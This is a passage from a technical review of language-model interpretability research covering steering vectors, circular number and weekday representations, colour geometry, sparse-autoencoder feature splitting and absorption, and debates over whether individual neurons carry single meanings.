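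The team nevertheless argues that the domains have a similar internal structure. They compared the shapes of the point clouds formed by the parents' directions, using a method that tracks how points join into clusters and loops as the linking distance grows. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of this gap may come from processing, because the hierarchical points were outputs of the learned maps, scaled to length 1, while the noun points were activations taken directly from the model.

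The interventions show that a child's activation contains a category part that affects the model's answer about its parent. The team measured only the probabilities of the parents' names, so the results don't show whether adding "part of Japan" would make both "Tokyo" and "Osaka" more probable as answers.

### How much context changes the common part

Steering with one fixed vector works best if the same change suits every word. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, examined how context shifts the activations of about 1,000 words in 23 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They placed each word in a neutral phrase ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that drew attention to, for example, its category or sensory properties. They subtracted the word's activation in the neutral phrase from its activation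 in each of the other five.

The words moved in different directions and by different amounts, but their shifts had a substantial common part. A typical shift was about 38–50° from the average direction (a cosine of roughly 0.65–0.8), compared with 90° for random directions. The most important direction explained only 7–15% of the variance in the shifts, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. But this kind of analysis normally subtracts the average shift first, in which case the percentage would not measure how large the common part is.

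Some of the individual variation was related to the words' meanings. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones, with rank correlations between −0.21 and −0.41 in four models. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. Colour words are concrete and have close neighbours, so one fixed vector might suit them better than it suits most words, but these correlations are too weak for a firm prediction.

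The pattern of shifts was also similar across models. The team predicted an unseen word's shift in one model by averaging other words' shifts in that model, giving more weight to words whose shifts were closer to the unseen word's in a different model. These predictions were significantly better than chance. Hu and colleagues regard single-vector steering as a useful approximation that leaves out meaningful variation. They did not steer any models in these comparisons, so how much this variation matters for steering has to be inferred.

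### What the contrast cancels

The choice of contrast determines which of the two components a difference-of-means vector keeps. Subtracting blue from red gives

$$(c + d_{\text{red}}) - (c + d_{\text{blue}}) = d_{\text{red}} - d_{\text{blue}}$$

The red-minus-blue vector raises "red" at the expense of "blue". Subtracting a neutral activation $n$ from the red activation instead gives $c + d_{\text{red}} - n$, which keeps the common colour component $c$ and should raise the other colours too. Averaging the activations for many colours before subtracting $n$ cancels most of the individual components and leaves a vector for colour in general. An experimenter can therefore get either a selective direction or a shared one from the same model. If a red-minus-blue vector fails to raise "green", that is not evidence against a common colour component, because the subtraction cancels it.

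The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an experiment that contrasts two members of one category. Its author had Claude build a steering vector for Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence stating that the caracara is one or the other. The models then had to say what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. At each steering strength, the author recorded the share of answers containing the word "owl" and the model's score on five simple Python questions.

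The post defines the steering window as the range of strengths at which the model gives the wrong answer but can still program reasonably well. The window was narrower in larger models, and the largest models could not be steered to "owl" because they became incoherent first. The author repeated the experiment on the three smallest models with two more questions, using vectors for Sydney minus Canberra and Venus minus Mercury. The window was again narrower in larger models, and the planet question was the easiest to steer.

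The "bird" component should cancel in owl minus hawk, leaving only the difference between the two birds. Individual components might therefore be harder to steer with than category components. The experiment does not test this, because it does not compare the result with an owl-minus-neutral vector or a general bird vector. In a comment, the author suggests instead that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which makes the facts harder to override with a single vector. Commenters pointed out that the method was very simple and suggested steering at more layers.

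The caracara question is also weaker because its vector pushes away from "hawk", so it doesn't directly oppose the correct answer, "falcon". The other two questions used the correct answer as the contrast and showed the same trend, so this weakness can't fully explain the trend. Counting answers that contain "owl" would also include a reply that the caracara is not an owl.

### What this predicts for pairs

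The split into two components easily explains a vector that raises every colour. A vector that raises only two of them needs something more. If the two colours belong to a subcategory, they have a further component in common. "Red" and "orange", for example, could both contain a component for warm colours:

- red: (2, 1, 1, 0)
- orange: (2, 1, −1, 0)
- blue: (2, −1, 0, 1)
- green: (2, −1, 0, −1)

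The first entry represents colour, the second separates warm colours from cool ones, and the last two separate the two colours within each pair. Adding (0.25, 0.5, 0, 0) to the final vector raises the logits of "red" and "orange" by 1 and leaves those of "blue" and "green" unchanged. The logit of a number word with zeros in all four entries would also stay the same, so this is a shared direction for the two warm colours with a margin of 1.

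The same is possible for "red" and "blue". Adding (0.25, 0, 0.5, 0.5) raises both by 1 and leaves "orange" and "green" unchanged, but it takes a push of length 0.75 instead of 0.56. Raising "red" and "green" also takes a push of length 0.75. Any pair can therefore rise together, but only pairs within a subcategory can do so with the shorter push, so a search would not favor "red" and "blue" over "red" and "green".

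If a vector for "red" and "orange" works through a component for warm colours, it should also raise "yellow", even if nobody used that word to find the vector. A vector that repeatedly raises "red" and "blue" but no other colour would need a different explanation, such as a subcategory based on the colours of American political parties. Two colours could also rise together without a subcategory because they are next to each other on a curve. The WordNet results cannot show which explanation is correct, because Park and colleagues included only categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary.

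## Numbers and colours arranged on curves

If related answers lie on a smooth curve, steering in a straight line most increases the probability of the answers nearest to that direction, so neighbours on the curve become more likely together.

### Ten digits on a circle

Suppose the unembedding vectors of the digits 0 to 9 all have length 1 and lie in one plane, spaced 36° apart around a circle. A push of strength $\alpha$ changes a digit's logit by $\alpha$ times the cosine of the angle between the push and the digit's vector. A push midway between 3 and 4 is 18° from each, so the cosine is 0.951 for both. It is 0.588 for 2 and 5, zero for 1 and 6, and negative for the other four digits. If the logits start equal, a push of strength 10 gives "3" and "4" 48.7% of the probability each, and "2" and "5" 1.3% each.

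Among the digits, this vector is a shared direction for 3 and 4. At strength $\alpha$, it raises both by $0.363\,\alpha$ more than the closest other digits, so a margin of 1 requires a strength of about 2.8. Every two neighbours on the circle, including 9 and 0, have a direction like this, so 3 and 4 are not a special pair.

A push aimed straight at 3 still has a projection of 0.809 on the directions for 2 and 4. At strength 10, it gives "3" a probability of 77% and each neighbour 11%. No push in the plane can raise 3 and leave both neighbours unchanged, because it would have to be perpendicular to both of their directions, which lie along different lines. A direction can raise 3 without its neighbours only if 3 also has an individual component outside the plane.

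A push can't raise only two digits if they are not neighbours. The vectors for 3 and 5 add up to 1.618 times the vector for 4, so the average gain of 3 and 5 is always 0.809 times the gain of 4, and any push that raises both raises 4 by more than their average. In an unordered category, by contrast, a push can raise any two members without the rest.

### Waves that group distant numbers

Larger numbers can lie on several circles at once. Give each number $a$ the value

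$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

A single direction can also raise numbers that are far apart, if its effect on each number follows a wave that repeats every $T$ numbers. With $T = 2$, the wave is 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one, so a push along the direction raises 4 and 96 equally. With $T = 10$, a wave that peaks at 3 also peaks at 13, 23 and all other numbers ending in 3.

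A combination of waves can single out a smaller set of numbers. If waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 all peak at 14, their sum is 3 at 14, 24 and 114, but only 0.12 at 15 and 0.5 at 16. This means 16 gains more than 15, although it is further from 14. To separate 14 from 24, a model also needs a longer wave or a component that grows steadily with the number.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such waves in GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260. They took the dot product of each layer's output with the unembedding vectors to see which numbers that output promoted. On "Put together 15 and 93", where the answer is 108, the feed-forward network in layer 33 promoted the even numbers. It did this by adding a single vector to the residual stream, which comes close to a shared direction for even numbers.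 But the model computed that vector itself for one prompt, and they compared its effect only across numbers.

Filtering out some of the waves showed that the model needed them. Removing the long waves from the feed-forward outputs reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, and the answers tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit correct. Removing the waves of period 10 or less from the attention outputs reduced accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. GPT-4's errors on such sums were all multiples of 10, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of similar waves. This is weak evidence, because mistakes in carrying a digit produce the same errors.

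Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, put the waves and the steady component into one formula for the activation at a number $a$:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ holds one fixed vector for each term. With a single period, the points form a helix, a circle stretched into the shape of a spiral staircase. The best fit for addition used periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, for a total of nine terms.

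One experiment on GPT-J changed the first number in a sum, then inserted an activation for the original number to measure how far this restored the logit of the original answer. The true activation raised that logit by 8.34, the helix's approximation by 7.21, an approximation from the nine directions of greatest variation by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, and the model may use further structure for those tasks.

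### Circles of days and months

Weekdays and months repeat, so they fit naturally on a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circles for both in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. A circle can exist without helping the model do a task. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but solved only 8 of 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is", while Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29.

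Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models used the circle by moving the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on it and setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the angle.

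Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, dispute that models do the arithmetic by moving around these circles. They studied Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model's representation of the month named in the question lies on a circle. At the last position of the prompt, where the model combines the month with the number, information about the answer was already present after layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22–25.

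Layer 18 computes an ordinary sum. Copying the relevant part of the activation from a question about August, the eighth month, into an addition prompt tended to make the model answer 14. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months produced "February". The same 28 neurons in layer 18 did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. These results are compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which changed the activation at the day named in the question, but count against their wider claim that the circle is the basic unit of the computation.

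The copied activation raised the probability of 114 along with 14. The team suggests that the model never needs the hundreds digit for such small sums. The waves fit this explanation because the team recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so each wave has the same value at 14 and 114. The two distant numbers thus rose together for a reason unrelated to any category containing just those two. The experiment did not test a fixed steering vector, because it replaced part of an activation and the change differed from prompt to prompt.

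### Whether anything lies between the points

A circle drawn through a model's representations of the seven weekdays contains infinitely many other points, and researchers disagree about whether those points have any meaning in the model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 28 for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the activation with successive points along either the curve or a straight line between two answers.

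Steering along the curve moved the probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. Months, letters and ages gave similar results. The curved paths on average did 2.8 times better on a measure of distance from the model's normal outputs.

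These jumps would not occur if the answers lay on a flat circle and were scored only by dot products. In the ten-digit example, the straight line from 3 to 6 passes nearest to 4 and then to 5, so each would become the top answer in turn. The jumps suggest that the weekdays also have individual components outside the circle's plane, or that the remaining layers respond nonlinearly to the activation.

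Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to form a ring. They steered Llama-3.1-8B around the same kind of curve at layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. It changed much more smoothly when they steered at layer 28, which they attribute to that layer's closeness to the output. Smooth changes at layer 28 don't show that the earlier representation is continuous.

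Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that could fill the gaps between neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while steering by the same amount outside the ring, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

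When the text was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to one day's direction, so it did not fill the gaps between days either. Days of the week in ordinary web text also formed seven clusters after the team subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

If the gaps between weekdays are empty, an early push midway between Monday and Tuesday would tend to tip each prompt towards one day or the other. When results are averaged over many prompts, the push could look like a shared direction for both days. But the evidence for separate states has weaknesses. Part of the step pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names themselves, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations a model normally produces. Weekdays are also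 inherently separate, and the team leaves continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

### Colour words and colour space

Hues shade into one another, so a continuous curve is more plausible for them than for weekdays. If red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple were evenly spaced around a circle, red and blue would be 120° apart. A push midway between them would point at purple, with a projection of 1 on "purple" and 0.5 on each of "red" and "blue". Any push on this circle that raised both "red" and "blue" would raise "purple" more.

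The evidence for a colour circle in language models is mixed. Later papers cite *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) as showing that models' representations of colour align with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. A footnote in the 2021 paper says that a complete match is unlikely, because many things besides perception influence colour words.

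Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found that Llama-3-8B's representations of colours form a circle resembling the human colour wheel. The circle was clearest in the early-middle layers and faded in later ones. Their prompts named colours by hex codes such as #9B081A, which give the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers. The circle may therefore come from how the model processes those numbers, and it doesn't show that the model represents the words "red" and "orange" close together.

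Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used verbal descriptions of colours in several languages and found a much weaker match. They compared the similarities between descriptions in six models with the similarities between the colours in CIELAB. Scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, peaking in the early to middle layers and falling sharply towards the output. The match between different languages was better, at 0.15 to 0.7, so the models seem to have learned an arrangement of colour descriptions that only weakly reflects how colours look.

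The descriptions included fanciful names such as "garden's darkest night", and Loyola and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens in each description. Both choices could hide a circle of basic colour words. Neither 2026 study steered a model along its colour geometry, so whether steering towards "red" also makes "orange" more likely remains untested. If a colour circle exists mainly in the middle layers, it can affect the answer only as far as the later layers pass it on.

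### Describing a curve with ordinary directions

A circular arrangement is compatible with the idea that activations are sums of directions. A circle lies in a plane, so every point on it is a weighted sum of two perpendicular directions, with the cosine and sine of the angle as the weights. Each point on Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is likewise a weighted sum of nine fixed vectors. Engels and colleagues accept this and call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace.

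Engels and colleagues argue that the two directions are not separate features. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some choice of axes makes its coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or splits it into parts that are never active together, as breeds of dog might be. A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are not independent, for example, because knowing the cosine leaves only two possible values for the sine. They scored 1,000 groups of dictionary vectors from GPT-2 on these criteria, and the groups for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

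This test can distinguish a ring from two independent directions, but not a continuous ring from seven isolated points at the corners of a heptagon. It also uses only the distribution of activations, so it can't show whether later layers use the two coordinates together. Dictionaries don't settle the matter either, because they can represent a curve by a few directions that span it or by many units that each cover a stretch of it, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*.

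A more recent method does not assume straight directions. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, look for concept manifolds, which can be curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents. They took the activations of 100,000 tokens at each layer, compressed them to 50 dimensions in a way that keeps neighbours together, and counted each dense region as one concept. A median of 45% of tokens fell into such a region. The regions matched well between Qwen models of different sizes but poorly between Qwen and Llama. Within one Llama-based model, supervised fine-tuning changed them more than the later training stages did.

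This procedure doesn't distinguish a curve from a set of separate directions. It counts any dense region as a concept, whether the region is a curve, a round blob or a narrow bundle around one direction. It could treat the seven weekdays as one region or as seven, depending on how densely the activations fill the space between them.

Specht and colleagues also report that their measure picks out neighbouring layers more clearly than the alternatives. It scored 2.5, compared with 1.9 for a linear measure based on principal components and 1.3 for another linear measure. But a nonlinear version of the second linear measure scored 1.7, less than the one based on principal components, so a high score is not evidence that concepts are curved.

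Describing the circle as two directions does not settle the disagreements about the model. When Engels and colleagues moved a weekday's activation around the plane, Mistral's answers followed the angle, which suggests that later layers use both coordinates together. Llama does not seem to add months that way, and evidence from Gupta and colleagues suggests that the gaps between weekdays have no meaning.

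### Telling a curve from a cluster

Steering should have different side effects depending on whether the digits lie on a curve or in a cluster. The table shows the change in each digit's logit per unit of steering strength. In the cluster, each digit has its own component of length 1, perpendicular to the other digits' components, and steering pushes along those components.

| Arrangement and direction | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
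|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, aimed at 3 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Circle, halfway from 3 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Cluster, aimed at 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster, halfway from 3 to 6 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

On the circle, the effect on other digits shrinks with their distance from 3. In the cluster, the effect is the same for all the other digits, and adding a category component would raise them all by the same amount. For real words, an experimenter would also have to subtract the effect predicted from the unembedding vectors.

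The second test is to rotate the direction from 3 to 6 while keeping its length fixed. On the circle, the top answer goes from "3" to "4" to "5" to "6", and the probabilities shift smoothly between neighbours. In the cluster, the logits also change smoothly, but the top answer goes straight from "3" to "6", so the order of the answers is more informative than smoothness alone. Weekdays or hues would suit this test better than large numbers, because the waves for large numbers can raise 16 more than 15 when the target is 14.

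Seven separate states arranged in a ring would also pass both tests near the output. Distinguishing them from a continuous curve requires applying the rotation at an early layer, where Gupta and colleagues found steps. A continuous curve should produce gradual changes there too, and some ordinary inputs should produce activations between the named points.

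## How broad a concept one internal unit stands for

A model could divide colours finely or coarsely, whether they lie on a curve or form a cluster. The grain of an internal unit is how broad its concept is. One unit might stand for crimson, another for red and another for colour. Adding the output of a coarse unit, such as the one for colour, should raise "red" and "blue" together, whereas a model with only fine units would need at least two to do the same.

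Researchers have studied how broad a concept one unit stands for, using three kinds of unit. Dictionary vectors come from a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of an already trained model. Neurons are parts of the model itself. Token directions come from measuring how a change in an activation affects the score the model later gives each token in its vocabulary.

The range of inputs that activate a unit can differ in breadth from the range of outputs it promotes. For example, a neuron might respond to every colour word but raise only the logit for "paint". Researchers therefore need to measure the two separately.

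### Splitting and absorption in dictionaries

In a common version of the sparse autoencoder, the dictionary vectors $d_i$ have length 1, their coefficients $f_i$ for an activation $a$ are zero or positive, and training minimises

$$\Big\lVert a - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. Neither term involves concepts, so how broad a concept each unit stands for depends on whatever makes their sum small.

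Suppose a layer's activation is (2, 1) for red and (2, −1) for blue. If the dictionary has one unit, the best choice is (1, 0), which stands for colour and leaves a squared error of 1 for each word. If it has two, training can place one along (2, 1) and the other along (2, −1), and the error nearly vanishes. Replacing the colour unit with a red unit and a blue unit in this way, although the model is the same, is called feature splitting.

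In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that enlarging the dictionary of units for a one-layer language model could split a broad unit into narrower ones. A small dictionary had one unit for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three units for the same text. One fired mostly on the letters, one mostly on the digits, and one on strings that encode readable text.

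Feature absorption has a different cause, the penalty on coefficients. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) for most colours and (2, 1) for red. A dictionary with the units (1, 0) for colour and (0, 1) for redness reconstructs red with coefficients of 2 and 1, a total of 3. If the second unit points along (2, 1) instead, it can reconstruct red alone, with a coefficient of 2.24. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every colour, but the second has a smaller penalty. Training therefore tends towards a "colour" unit that fires on every colour except red. The same holds for any narrow concept that never occurs without a broader one, because a diagonal is shorter than the two perpendicular sides combined.

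Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *A is for Absorption*. They studied spelling because the right answer is known for every word. In Gemma-2-2B, one dictionary unit appeared to stand for words that begin with S, but on "short" a unit specific to that word fired instead, and its vector included the fact that the word begins with S. Their results suggest that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity is not enough to prevent this.

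Someone who looked only at when the units fire might conclude that the model does not represent red as a colour. Adding the absorbed colour unit, (1, 0), to an activation could suggest that it does. If the output vector for "red" is also (2, 1), adding the unit at strength 1 raises the logit for "red" by 2, as much as it raises the logits for the other colours.

### Does the grain belong to the model?

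*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger dictionaries only reveal the model's own units more completely, in which case splitting would stop once every unit had its own vector. It found that a larger dictionary was more complete, but its units were not more basic. When the researchers moved vectors from a large dictionary into a smaller one, some could replace vectors that were already there, while others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had missed something. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the vectors of the first, and a unit for Einstein broke down into units for scientists, Germany and famous people.

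The units in a dictionary depend on its random starting values as well as its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in those starting values. When each dictionary had 131,000 units for a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% were shared across runs, though the agreement also depended on the type of autoencoder. A unit for "red" in one run may therefore have no counterpart in the next, so its absence from a dictionary is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent red. Finding a readable unit isn't sufficient evidence that it does, because common summary scores often fail to distinguish dictionaries of trained networks from dictionaries of networks with random weights.

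The forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption behind the search for the right dictionary, which is that a model's computation consists of basic variables, each with a meaning people can understand. Even a very large catalogue of units could describe a model completely only if this is true. The post considers it possible that basic variables exist but many of them don't correspond to interpretable concepts. In that case, "red" and "colour" could both be useful descriptions without either being one of the model's units.

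A dictionary can separate red from blue only if the model's activations for them differ, so its units are not arbitrary. The dictionary's size, sparsity penalty and starting values influence which differences get their own units. Separate units for two concepts are therefore evidence that the model distinguishes them, but not that it stores them separately.

A single label can also hide a unit's breadth. PRISM (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*) can give one unit several descriptions. It collects texts on which the unit fires strongly, groups them by meaning and has a language model describe each group. It then scores how similar the descriptions are. A unit that fired on red, blue and green might get three closely related descriptions, while one that fired on red and tax law would get two unrelated ones. A method that gives each unit one label might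 call the first unit "colours" and miss one of the second unit's meanings. PRISM works on neurons as well as dictionary units. The number of descriptions partly depends on how finely the texts are grouped.

### Neurons as built-in steering vectors

A neuron in a feed-forward network computes a number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. In many recent models the number can be negative, which adds the output vector in reverse. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. In the earlier four-word model, a neuron with the output vector (0, 1, 0, 0) would favour "red" at its positive pole and "blue" at its negative one.

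Unlike dictionary units, neurons do not depend on a second round of training, so how broad a concept each one stands for is a property of the network itself. But for years, most researchers thought neurons mixed unrelated concepts too much to be studied. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

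Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped popularise this explanation but rejects it in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cats and cars share a V-shaped contour. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, flames and fox faces with the same outline also activate the neuron, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. On this reading, the neuron stands for a single concept that appears in several of the categories people expected to find.

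His experiments with image models bear most directly on grain. He changed InceptionV1's architecture and trained versions across a 300-fold range in size. In larger networks, neurons for specific cars replaced the single neuron that covered many kinds of car in smaller ones. This resembles feature splitting, but it happens while the network itself is being trained. The number of available units therefore affects the grain even without a dictionary, so the grain for cars differs between networks. The same might be true of colours in language models, though image models are only indirect evidence.

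In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

The offshoots come from what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but the first and last patterns look unrelated if you haven't seen the steps between them. A neuron that fires on several colours could have developed in the same way, starting with "red" and later responding to other colours.

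Cammarata acknowledges that the audit's percentages vary with how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A neuron that is narrow judged by its strongest activations can therefore be broad when all of them are counted. The percentages also depend on the tools used. Because the audit covered only the preceding text, it counted some of the Titanic neuron's activations as an unrelated job, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

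Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The increase must therefore come from the methods and the criteria, but it isn't clear how much comes from each. The 70% figure also reveals little about how broad those meanings are, because a neuron for "red" and a neuron for "any colour" would both count.

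### What the companion study adds

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another model. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter so little, there is good reason to judge a neuron by its strong ones, which are the narrower part of its range.

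The team also grouped each neuron's activity by function instead of topic. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the output, then sorted these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado", perhaps because both words end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

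Research agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but it is a weak test of how broad a concept each neuron stands for. Random text rarely mentions colours, so "fires on colours" and "fires on red" would both separate a red neuron's passages from random ones. Using passages about blue for comparison would be a stricter test. In a harder test, the judge simulated the neuron's activity token by token, and the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

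### Objections from other researchers

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the October essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about how finely to divide meanings, since the "diy" neuron has a single meaning only if a chain of related meanings counts as one. Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could mean something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks. So even if each neuron had a clear meaning, other concepts could exist only as combinations of neurons.

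inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the claim that few activations matter. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, between 1.4-fold in Granite and about sixfold in Qwen3.

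Tigges and colleagues found that the model they tested keeps a larger share of its active neurons than the 7.8% in the Goodfire paper, which left one always-active expert untouched. When that expert's neurons are included, the share is about 18% under the same rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The model therefore uses more of its weaker activations, and more of the broader meanings that come with them, than 7.8% suggests.

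These counts are compatible with the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plan to test separately, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have one clear job. But the counts make it unlikely that one neuron represents the whole of a concept such as "red". If thousands of neurons contribute to that concept, the breadth of a single neuron's job is different from the breadth of the concept.

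The group also found that part of the apparent selectivity may come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens routed to them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the identity of the token.

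### What neurons add to the output

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can still stand for a single word, which is visible only from its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on prompts about a password-cracking program and about the Gospels. The program is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and the neuron promotes "John" in the output for both.

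In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This weakens the idea that neurons are arbitrary mixtures of concepts. It doesn't show whether a neuron stands for a narrow concept or a broad one, because a neuron that raised two related concepts, such as "red" and "blue", would not count as an exception.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A steering vector that made several related words more likely might therefore resemble the combined output of such a group rather than that of any one neuron.

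Whether neurons are clean does not show whether a layer uses superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can have several meanings without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores red as (1, 1) and blue as (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the layer has room for both concepts, yet each neuron responds to both colours. Examining the neurons one at a time would show mixed units, even though a dictionary could recover one clean vector for each colour.

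### One direction for each token

The Jacobian lens starts from words instead of parts of the network. For a single prompt, $J^{\top} w_y$ is the direction at an earlier layer that most efficiently raises the logit of token $y$. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average the Jacobian over many prompts and positions:

$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad v_y = \bar{J}_\ell^{\top} w_y$$

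Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The average is over 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text. Averaging removes much of what is specific to one context, and including later positions captures words that the model might say later. Each vocabulary token has one direction $v_y$ per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $\bar{J}_\ell$, apply the usual rescaling and unembedding, and rank the tokens by score.

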